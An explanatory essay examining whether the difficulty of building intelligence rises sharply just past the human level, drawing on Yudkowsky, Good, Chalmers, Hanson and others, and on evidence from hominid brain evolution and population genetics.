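# Does Building Intelligence Get Sharply Harder Just Past the Human Level?

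## What does the claim say?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2013 that the difficulty of building intelligence has "no known reason to possess the specific irregularity of curving sharply upward" just past the human level. The claim appears in section 3 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his technical report on how fast an AI could improve itself. On this view, human ability is not a natural stopping place for machines. If he is wrong, AI could stall near the human level for a long time, or for good.

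The claim is part of an older argument about machines that design machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

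Good's argument starts from a machine already far more intelligent than people, which someone must first build. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He was guessing that the next step above the human level is cheap.

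He had made a bolder version of it earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, took the main problem to be a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would take many times the expense; from the baby, a small percentage more would reach "the baby Newton and better". He offered no calculation for any of this. (He also guessed 1978 as the date, which gives some idea of how far to trust the figures.)

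Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering events towards outcomes that rank high by some preference, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue steered its games against Garry Kasparov towards wins. Cross-domain means that this ability works in many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Efficient means using little time or computation, which rules out natural selection because it solves problems of every kind but very slowly. Yudkowsky does not rely heavily on this definition. He notes that early enquirers into fire did better to point at the hot bright stuff coming off the sticks than to define it as the release of phlogiston.

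### The difficulty curve

Effort is the research labour, computing power or, for animals, natural selection that goes into raising ability. The difficulty curve shows the total effort needed to reach each level of ability. The table below gives invented figures for this total, on a scale of ability where a typical person scores 5.

| Ability | No sharp upturn | Lump | Steeper slope | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
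| 3 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 5 (typical person) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 270 | 270 | out of reach |
| 7 | 112 | 292 | 490 | out of reach |
| 8 | 136 | 316 | 730 | out of reach |

In the case with no sharp upturn at 5, returns still diminish, because each step takes a little more effort than the last: 16, then 18, 20, 22 and 24.

A lump is a one-time extra effort, here 180 units, after which the next steps take 22 and 24 units, as they would have without it. For instance, machines might need a new method of learning that takes researchers decades to find and then works as well as the old one did. With a steeper slope, every step past the human level takes ten times the effort it otherwise would. A wall is a level that no amount of effort gets past. The lump and the steeper slope take the same total effort to reach level 6, so a laboratory that had just passed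 the human level could not yet tell whether later steps would be easier.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes three places where someone who doubts Good's argument might put such an obstacle. People might be as intelligent as any system can be, which would be a wall. They might instead be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. That is a wall for anyone who improves designs in small steps, but only a lump for anyone who finds a way to leap to a better design. Or the limit might lie in the builders, whose ability to create intelligence might happen to run out once they have created their equals. Chalmers sees little reason in advance to believe any of these.

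A "sharp" increase in difficulty has to be a break with the earlier trend, which is presumably why Yudkowsky speaks of an irregularity. A curve can be very steep without such a break. Suppose total effort doubles with every level: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Someone at level 5 would find that the next level takes as much effort as all the previous ones combined, and might well call that a cliff. But the same was true at levels 2 and 3, so the curve is still following its earlier trend.

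The claim is also somewhat vague about where the break would occur. Yudkowsky writes only of "human equivalence". Chalmers uses two markers: a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A curve could pass the first marker smoothly and bend at the second.

### Does the scale make the bend?

The ability scores in the table are made up, and nobody has a natural unit of intelligence to replace them with. Chalmers raises this problem for Good's argument. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. For example, if four machines, each designed by the one before, score 2, 4, 8 and 16, the gains are growing. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains are equal. Taking logarithms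 again gives scores of 0, 1, about 1.58 and 2, and progress now seems to be slowing. Chalmers proposes using only measures that agree well enough with the intuitive idea of intelligence.

Rescaling can also make the difficulty curve steep, straight or flat, depending on the units chosen. So "curving sharply upward" might seem to describe only the units.

An abrupt bend, however, survives a smooth change of scale. Let E(a) be the total effort needed to reach ability a, and let g(a) be the score a new scale gives that ability. The slope of the curve on the new scale is the old slope divided by the rate at which the new scores rise, E′(a) / g′(a). With the steeper slope in the table, E′ jumps roughly tenfold at the human level. If g is a logarithm, a square or any other smoothly changing formula, g′ is practically the same just below that level as just above it, so the tenfold jump remains.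 To erase it, the new scale would have to start giving ten times as many points per step at exactly the level of a typical person. A lump disappears only if the scale leaves a gap there, and a wall only if the scale stretches the last interval below human ability out to infinity. Likewise, a smooth curve acquires an abrupt bend at the human level only on a scale with a kink there. All of these scales single out humans, so whether the curve has a sharp upturn at the human level is a real question about the world.

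This defence does not cover gentle bends. A logarithm can produce a gradual steepening, or remove one, without paying any attention to people.

The scales in actual use may also be misleading. An exam that people wrote for people has a top mark, and a machine that reaches it stops improving on that exam even if its ability keeps growing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. That is a fair answer if the question is whether superintelligence would matter, but it doesn't help with the difficulty curve, because a human-centred measure is the kind that can put a false bend at the human level.

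Yudkowsky thinks the curve relating effort to intelligence is almost certainly different for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers. A bend in one curve, or the lack of one, therefore does not settle whether the others bend.

### Stronger claims that it resembles

Yudkowsky's sentence is compatible with a ceiling on intelligence. In the next sentence he makes a separate claim about headroom, the distance from human ability to the highest ability that can be built. His evidence for that claim comes mostly from psychology. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, for example, and he takes this and much else like it to show that the human mind is far from the best possible design. In a footnote he grants that an AI's changes to its own code will hit a ceiling at some point, and Chalmers likewise expects physics to impose limits. Even if building intelligence doesn't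 get sharply harder just past the human level, there could be a limit at twice human ability, or at a million times.

Acceleration is a further claim. For Good's chain of machines to keep going, more intelligent systems must be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He describes how it might fail: a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, that one yields 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if the series continued forever, the total gain would be only about a fifth. Steadily shrinking returns are enough to produce this result, without a sharp rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky himself sketches a similar future, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which computing power has to grow exponentially for performance to grow linearly. Engineers in that world can build an AI as able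 as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it is not worth the cost. Working out whether progress would speed up requires growth equations, which depend on the shape of the whole difficulty curve and on who is doing the research.

The philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. The claim that difficulty does not rise sharply just past the human level is about how hard it is to increase the quantity. It does not by itself imply that growth will accelerate or that it will bring a discontinuity.

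A curve with no bend at the human level is compatible with both fast and slow progress to superintelligence, though people also associate the argument with a takeover of the world in a weekend. Yudkowsky took that possibility seriously, but his 2013 scenario allows "months or years, or days or seconds" between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. Chalmers, to be conservative, allows decades for each step. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, reports that few people now find an overnight leap plausible, since experiments still take time to run.

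### From 1998 to 2013

Yudkowsky had been working towards the point for fifteen years, and he began by predicting a bottleneck rather than a smooth curve. In September 1998 he replied to the futurist Max More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. The reply, *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), was a mailing-list post with extracts from his own essay *Singularity Analysis*. The essay predicts that AI would get stuck earlier, at the stage where it can tidy up its code without understanding its own architecture. An AI with human programming skill would avoid this bottleneck, because that skill is so powerful in a machine.

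The next day, the economist Robin Hanson joined the discussion with *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), which picked out Yudkowsky's idea of a "Transcend Point", past which each gain in intelligence brings a gain in efficiency. Hanson objected that improvers take the easy big wins first, that growth comes from the whole economy and not from one creature working on itself, and that easy big wins are rare anyway. Yudkowsky quoted these objections in another post that day, also titled *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He answered that the history of AI consists of "breakthroughs and bottlenecks", and guessed again that the first bottleneck would come before human intelligence. So he expected several of these, but below the human level. Hanson's three objections concern diminishing returns and the division of labour, and whether they hold doesn't depend on the level of ability.

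Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter again in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and also reprints the 2013 report. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He then asked why Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and much else with a similar plan, came nowhere near taking over the world. His answer was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. This dispute, too, was about speed and who gets ahead, and hardly about the human level itself.

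The 2013 sentence is more cautious. "No known reason" means that nobody has found one, which is strong evidence only if people understand the subject well. In the same paper, Yudkowsky contrasts AI with the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody understands the possible algorithms for thinking that well. Researchers who know so little could easily have missed a reason.

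At least one possible reason has been in print since 1962, when Good suggested in a note to his article that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might face insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. This would explain why people as a whole are not much more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, among them that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy, and he thought it "odds on" that machines face no ceiling short of gifted human work. We therefore lack evidence for a reason more than we lack ideas for one. That lack of evidence is compatible with a bend almost anywhere on the difficulty curve, and the case against a bend at the human level in particular has to rest on how narrow that level is.

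## Why would a sharp upturn right at the human level be unlikely?

The human level, which in this section means the ability of typical people unless the text mentions the best experts, is the point evolution had reached when people began to build machines. Natural selection worked slowly on brains made of living cells, while engineers work with chips and software and can plan ahead. The history that put people at their present level therefore seems to have little to do with what makes an engineer's next step hard. If the two are unrelated, a sharp upturn in difficulty for engineers could come far below the human level or far above it, and an upturn just past it would be a coincidence.

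Yudkowsky writes later in his 2013 report that "specific complex irregularities with no observational support have low prior probability". Prior probability is how likely something is before anyone looks at the evidence for it. He is discussing whether engineers might build a mind like that of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, and then struggle with the last step, but the principle is general. A curve can be irregular in many ways, so each particular way gets only a small share of the total probability. He also concedes that the curves for evolution and engineering are related in ways "bound to be irregular somewhere", so an outcome that many different irregularities would produce can be quite likely. A hard stretch at some point in AI research is such an outcome, but a hard stretch just past the human level is much more specific.

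Yudkowsky had already used this reasoning in his 2008 debate with Hanson, calling it "antiprediction". His example was a man who put his odds of winning a new lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Telling the man that he won't win sounds like a bold forecast, but it only treats his ticket like the millions of others. By the same reasoning, "AI will not stall at the human level" sounds bold only because the human level stands out to people. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a lottery has a known number of equally likely tickets, while there is no known set of equally likely points where the difficulty curve could turn sharply upward.

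On similar grounds, Chalmers does not find a "great deal of antecedent plausibility" in obstacles at just our level. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound, or come close to one. Some animal lineages had been growing more intelligent for hundreds of millions of years, and the bound would have had to stop them just before humans began building machines.

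Chalmers thinks a local peak is less likely because minds can differ along an enormous number of dimensions, and every direction away from a peak has to lead downhill. If a design could vary in 20 independent directions, each with an even chance of leading downhill, about one random design in a million would be a peak. But this calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because natural selection moves designs uphill, so evolved designs end up on peaks far more often than random ones.

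### Putting numbers on it

Suppose the difficulty curve runs from the simplest animal minds to the best machine that engineers could ever build, and is divided into 20 equal stretches. If the curve has exactly one bend, which is equally likely to be in any stretch, the chance that it lies in the one just past the human level is 1 in 20.

The chance is higher if the curve has more bends. If each bend independently has a 5 per cent chance of falling just past the human level, the chance that at least one falls there is 14 per cent with three bends and 40 per cent with ten. Anyone who thinks the curves must be irregular somewhere should therefore put the chance of trouble at the human level above 5 per cent. But if there are many bends, researchers would already have met and passed several on the way up.

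A mechanism that ties the bend to people changes the figure much more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a mechanism exists and puts the bend just past the human level. In the other 80 per cent of cases the bend falls at random, as before, and has a 5 per cent chance of landing there. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 per cent. In general, if the mechanism has probability *m* and a share *w* of the curve counts as just past people, the chance is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *w*.

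| Credence in a mechanism tied to people | One stretch of 20 counts | Four stretches of 20 count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 24% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 60% |

In the 24 per cent case, five-sixths of the total comes from the mechanism and one-sixth from chance. The argument from prior probability addresses only the part from chance, so it is only as strong as the case against mechanisms that would put the upturn at the human level.

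Many possible obstacles have no particular connection to the human level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best algorithms and hardware, resources would limit intelligence, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and growth beyond it is slow. The paper also describes how self-improvement might level off well below any such limit. Ability *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*) − *g*(*A*), where the drag *g* is close to zero at the start but catches up with *f* at some level *A*\*, and growth stops there. *A*\* depends on the two functions, and nothing in the equation sets it at the human level.

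In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect the level AI reaches to depend on diminishing returns or on hard limits to computing power. They do not think a plateau at or near human intelligence is likely, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives", because engineers can speed up software and copy it exactly, and the copies can share what they learn. The qualification about collectives matters because a single AI might stall at about human level while a million copies of it, working together, did not.

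### Did evolution get stuck here?

People might be at their present level because evolution could not easily get any further. If difficulty rises sharply past some level, natural selection will reach that level and then stay there for a long time, so the most intelligent species at a random moment will probably be just below the bend. A bend just past people would then not be a coincidence. If people are four times as likely to be at their present level with a bend just past it as without one, the 5 per cent probability of such a bend rises to about 17 per cent.

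The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers another explanation for why human intelligence is at its current level. In *Superintelligence* (2014; quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*), he suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled this niche because they got there first. This explanation depends on technology advancing faster than genes spread. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a gene that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, or about 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. People went from the first farms to computers in about half that time. The first species able to start a technological civilisation would therefore build computers before its brain had changed much, whether or not greater intelligence was sharply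 harder to build.

Human ability would then be the lowest level that is enough for a certain job, and would not be evidence for or against a peak. If Bostrom is right, humans are equally likely to be at their current level with or without a bend there, so the probability of a bend falls from 17 per cent back to 5.

His account assumes that civilisation began fairly soon after some species became capable of it, which has to be checked against the fossil record. If people had much the same brains for hundreds of thousands of years before the first farms, evolution had time to go further but apparently did not, and that would need explaining. Even if evolution did get stuck, engineers may not face the same obstacle.

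But a species barely clever enough for technology may not be clever enough to design minds better than its own. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would then improve at a runaway pace. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he says that people "may or may not" have enough intelligence to design the machine that starts an intelligence explosion. He thinks it assumes the conclusion to argue that they do because they have a unique ability to build mental tools. So Bostrom's point removes one reason to expect the upturn at the human level, but the limits of human designers could still be another.

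### Limits on the builders

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy repeats such a worry from his earlier work. People have access to their source code, in the form of DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be to overcome the "complexity barrier" to understanding itself. If understanding a mind always takes a more capable mind, human engineers who rely on understanding will get stuck at about their own level, so the sharp upturn would occur there because humans are the ones building the AI.

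Builders can succeed without understanding what they build, however. Evolution produced people without any understanding of how to do so, which is one of Chalmers's reasons for expecting that human-level AI is possible. Going beyond that level, in his account, depends on whether the method that produces a human-level machine is "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not necessarily produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has the same problem, because a more faithful emulation is only a better copy of the same person. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible to him.

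The bend therefore depends partly on how engineers get to the human level. A project that copies people will stop at people, for a reason that has nothing to do with coincidence. (Chalmers thinks that even this project would help, since engineers could modify the emulated brains or run them faster.)

Walsh doubts that learning methods are so easy to extend, because machine-learning algorithms often stop improving at a task and no amount of tweaking seems to help. He also says that better speech recognisers had done nothing to improve deep learning, the method behind them. That was a fair example in 2016, but the point is weaker now, since Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI models already create better training data for their successors. An algorithm can stop improving at any level, and Walsh gives no reason why this should happen at the human level. One possible reason is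 that many systems learn from human work and might not get past the level of the people who produced it. This is probably the most serious candidate for a mechanism tied to people, and we can judge it by looking at how such systems have performed.

Yampolskiy reports that some experts consider the human level special because of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly the functions that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute. People then belong to the class of universal machines, and the thesis allows no higher class. But ordinary electronic computers, apart from their finite memory, have been in that class for decades, so their builders passed this threshold long before AI approached human ability. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), a critic of the idea of superhuman AI, also points out that no real computer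 has infinite memory or time, and that thinking is equivalent on all machines only "if you ignore time". Machines within the class can still differ enormously in speed, memory and method, and most of a difficulty curve for intelligence covers those differences.

### Equal stretches of what?

The 5 per cent figure assumes 20 *equal* stretches, which requires a scale of intelligence. A smooth change of scale cannot remove an abrupt bend, but it can change the probability that the bend lies near the human level. Suppose that ability runs from 1 to 1,000,000, with people between 50 and 150. If the bend is equally likely at every point, the chance that it falls in the human range is 1 in 10,000. If it is equally likely to fall in every tenfold step, as on a logarithmic scale, the chance is 8 per cent. Both calculations assume that the bend could be anywhere, but their results differ by a factor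 of about 800.

No one has a neutral scale of intelligence that would settle this question. Genewein and colleagues discuss one theoretical candidate, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle set, with more weight on simpler ones. The definition gives humans no special role. According to their paper, the score rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal. This mildly supports a curve with no bend at the human level, but engineers do not have ideal algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues expect that real systems may have jagged profiles of ability.

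The width of the human range also matters, since human intelligence is, as Walsh remarks, more like a probability distribution than a single point. If the range from the typical person to the best expert covers four of the 20 stretches, a random bend has a 20 per cent chance of falling within it. Results from games such as chess give some idea of how wide the range is. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a machine at the level of the median person and "ASI" for one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. If "roughly human level" covers everything between those two, the range is wider still and a bend is more likely to fall within it.

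Kelly would reject the scale, because he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension and that a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla cannot be ranked on one ladder. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes several distinct skills, and every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author, because they are better at each skill.

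If Kelly is right, there are many difficulty curves. If ten abilities each have one bend, placed independently and at random among 20 stretches, the chance that most of them bend just past the human level is about three in a million, and the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. The first figure matters if a machine can make up for a weak ability with its strong ones. But if some tasks need all ten abilities, one bend there is enough to hold the machine up on those tasks. The Princeton post predicts that machines will pass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, and in that case there may be no single moment at which AI is "just past" the human level.

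### Who owes a reason?

Kelly instead asks what evidence there is "that the limit is not us", and why people could not be at or near the maximum. He says temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason presumably is too. This is a decent argument that a limit exists, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. Princeton CITP observes that a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people, not be unlimited.

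Walsh's more careful objection is that, although there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is at or close to a limit, there is equally little reason to think any limit must be far beyond it. His example is Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can keep up, which researchers infer from the correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Nobody would find this limit by studying the laws of physics, and intelligence may have similar ones. This seems right, and it restricts what the prior-probability argument can show. Someone who does not know where the bend is should doubt both that it comes immediately after the human level and that it is very far off. In the example with 20 stretches, the chance that the bend falls in the three stretches just past the human level is 15 per cent.

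AI progress also changes these numbers. Suppose people are at the top of the fourteenth of twenty stretches, and AI has passed through all fourteen without meeting a bend. If there is certainly one bend, it must be in the remaining six stretches, and the chance that it is in the next one is 17 per cent. Someone who started with even odds that there was no bend would put that chance at only 4 per cent. Smooth progress up to the human level is therefore reassuring mainly to those who already thought the curve might have no bend.

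Walsh also uses the ordinariness of the human level to argue against runaway progress. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the earth and Darwin that people differ little from apes, so Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is the tipping point. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts this as a question: "Why should the human level be special?" The question is fair, and anyone who uses this premise against a sharp upturn should also apply it to a sudden take-off. Chalmers partly agrees, since he allows that a self-improving system could in principle start from below the human level. But the two cases are not quite symmetrical. People do AI research, so a machine that matches the best researchers can take over their work. That is a specific reason to expect more research effort at about the level of the best experts, but not to expect the research to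 become harder or easier.

The same arithmetic shows how much the lack of a known reason for the bend should lower the estimate. The starting point is again 20 per cent credence in a mechanism that ties the bend to people. If researchers would have found a real mechanism half the time, and have not found one, that credence falls to 11 per cent and the total chance of a bend just past the human level falls to 16 per cent. If they would have found it nine times out of ten, the total falls to 7 per cent. The lower detection rate seems more realistic, and may still be too high, because nobody has a good theory of how hard minds are to improve.

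Growth often stops for reasons nobody foresaw. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite natural systems typically slow very fast growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this will happen for AI that improves AI. A forecaster who has seen many such curves may reasonably expect AI to level off without being able to say why. But the curves are only a reason to expect levelling off somewhere, and expecting it just past the human level would require a further reason.

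## What does human evolution show about the difficulty curve?

Natural selection raised intelligence from the level of an ape to the human level, which in this section means the ability of typical people. Yudkowsky takes his main evidence about the difficulty curve from fossils, which preserve some traces of that change. If building intelligence got much harder along the way, the last steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But he sees "no sign that evolution took ten times as long" over each further improvement in the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees).

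### The pace of brain growth

By his figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. He acknowledges that anyone can pick three names whose spacing suits the argument, but answers that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech all seem to change at a steady or slightly rising rate.

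Average brain volumes allow a rough check. The volumes and ages below come from *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026). The last column is the growth in volume between rows divided by the time between their average ages.

| Species | Average age (million years) | Average brain volume (cm³) | Growth per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.23 | 457 | – |
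| *Homo habilis* | 1.82 | 609 | 11 cm³ (2.1%) |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.96 | 949 | 39 cm³ (5.3%) |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.29 | 1,282 | 50 cm³ (4.6%) |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 0.04 | 1,469 | 75 cm³ (5.6%) |

Brain growth speeds up throughout when measured in cubic centimetres. In percentage terms, it speeds up once and then stays at about 5 per cent. Neither pattern looks like a tenfold slowdown. But some of these averages come from only a few skulls (six for *Homo habilis*), the species may not form a single line of descent, and not every branch evolved a large brain. *Homo naledi*, which lived about 270,000 years ago, had a brain of only 545 cm³.

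More careful statistics lead to a similar conclusion. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues fitted evolutionary models to 285 skulls, repeating each fit on 1,000 versions of the family tree and the dates because both are uncertain. They found that brains grew gradually within species, did not leap in size when a new species appeared, and grew faster in the later species.

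Over shorter periods, the trend is less regular. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. He found that brains hardly changed in size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, call the trend "extremely episodic and irregular". Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), who review the evidence on the pace of change in *Through Time and Across Traits*, expect noise over short periods and a trend over long ones if the pressure was weak but persistent. "Steady or slightly rising" is therefore a fair description of the long run, but it leaves out 800,000 years in which our ancestors'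 brains barely grew.

These arguments use time as a proxy for effort, which works only if selection was acting on brains. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, doubt that it acted steadily. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of how skulls change. For the main change in braincase shape in our own lineage, a random walk got 96 per cent of the statistical support and steady directional selection got under 4 per cent. For braincase size, a model with little change did best.

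However, the researchers' method penalises models with more parameters, and each lineage has only a few time steps. Before the penalty, directional selection fitted the main trends better, but not by enough to overcome it. The researchers also measured the outside of the skull, not the space for the brain. In announcing the study, the University of Tübingen said that the results provide no evidence that natural selection was insignificant.

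*Evolving a Field* (2026), a review of theories of human evolution, reaches the opposite conclusion about drift. It calculates how far brain size would wander by chance over 74,000 generations in a population with 5,000 effective breeders. The actual growth was 2.1 or 3.4 standard deviations from that expectation, depending on the model of drift. So selection probably did favour larger brains, but only weakly. Averaged over long periods, a selection strength of 0.01 would have been enough, meaning that individuals with brains 1 per cent larger had roughly 0.01 per cent more offspring.

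### The brain's energy bill

Yudkowsky bases a second argument on the human brain's energy use, which is roughly 20 per cent of the body's total. Selection tends to adjust a body until an extra unit of energy would add the same number of descendants wherever the body used it. If extra energy added more descendants in the immune system than in the brain, mutations that moved energy to the immune system would spread until the gains were equal.

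Now suppose that a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that the same thinking takes only 19 per cent of the body's energy. Selection could then favour a smaller brain that thinks as well as before, or a bigger one that thinks better. Yudkowsky compares the first case to a room that is already as bright as its owner likes, where more efficient bulbs simply cut the bill. An animal that can already outwit deer, and gains nothing from outwitting them more thoroughly, would evolve a smaller brain. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he concludes that more thinking was still worth its price. (Economists know this pattern as the Jevons paradox: lighting gets more efficient and people end up spending more on it.)

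A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this rules out. Suppose a brain of size *B*, running algorithms of efficiency *A*, produces an amount of thinking *T* = *A* × *B*, and every unit of brain uses the same amount of energy. Selection drives brains to the size that maximizes the benefit of thinking minus the burden of supplying that energy. The table shows how that size changes when the algorithms become four times as efficient.

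| Payoff from an amount of thinking *T* | Best brain size afterwards |
|---|---|
| √*T* | four times as large |
| ln *T* | unchanged |
| 1 − 1/*T* | half as large |

Returns diminish in all three cases. The growth of hominid brains is evidence against the second and third but is compatible with the first, in which doubling the payoff takes four times as much thinking. The energy argument is therefore evidence only against steeply falling returns.

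It also assumes that better algorithms were the main change. With the logarithmic payoff, the best brain size is inversely proportional to the effort needed to get each unit of energy. If meat and cooking had cut that effort to a quarter, brains would have quadrupled without any improvement in their algorithms. Hubbe and Harvati similarly suggest that animal food and cooking may have been among the changes that loosened the limits on brain size.

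The mathematical model in González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. In the model, brains grow because brain size is genetically correlated with the development of ovarian follicles, which selection favours, and not because selection favours larger brains. If something like this happened, we can't infer from brain size how useful an extra unit of brain was.

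Yudkowsky admits that the fourfold growth in brain size "tells us very little quantitatively" about returns. He is surest of a modest conclusion. Getting from *Australopithecus* to humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size on top of better algorithms, so the fossil record is hard to reconcile with any theory in which each equal gain in ability needs exponentially more hardware.

### How small can a useful mutation be?

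His next argument uses two standard formulas from population genetics. If carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else, *s* is the mutation's fitness advantage. The mutation starts in one individual and usually dies out by chance within a few generations. Its probability of spreading to the whole population is only about 2*s*.

If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to replace the old version in a population of *N*. The number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per generation, so it takes roughly ln(*N*)/*s* generations to go from one copy to about half the population, and about as long again to displace the old version from the other half. Yudkowsky's figure of 875 generations comes from *s* = 3 per cent and *N* = 500,000, for which ln(*N*) is 13.1 and 2 × 13.1 / 0.03 is about 875.

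The table gives the same calculation for smaller advantages, assuming 25 years per generation. The last column is the chance of spreading multiplied by the size of the gain, which shows how much progress the same supply of mutations would bring.

| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years | Progress relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 | 1/9 |
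| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 | 220,000 | 1/100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 | 1/900 |

A mutation that brings a smaller advantage is also less likely to spread. If improving a hominid brain had become so hard that a typical useful mutation brought a tenth of its former benefit, progress would have slowed to about a hundredth of its old pace, which would look like a complete stop in the fossil record. Hominid brains did stop growing for long periods, but growth always resumed until very recently. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefit per mutation cannot have fallen far.

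The limit is fairly loose. If each useful mutation brought a third of the benefit, progress would slow ninefold, but nine times as many useful mutations would make up for it. Larger populations produce more mutations, and selection can act on more of them at once if it is concentrated on brains. But offsetting a tenfold fall in benefit would take a hundredfold increase in the supply of useful mutations, which is hard to imagine before farming.

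A more serious problem is that *s* measures fitness, while the difficulty curve is about ability. A mutation's advantage is the ability it adds multiplied by the number of extra offspring that each unit of ability brings. If hominids came to compete more and more through intelligence, each unit might have brought ten times as many extra offspring as before. Later mutations could then have added a tenth as much ability as earlier ones with no change in *s*, so the drop would not show up in the formulas.

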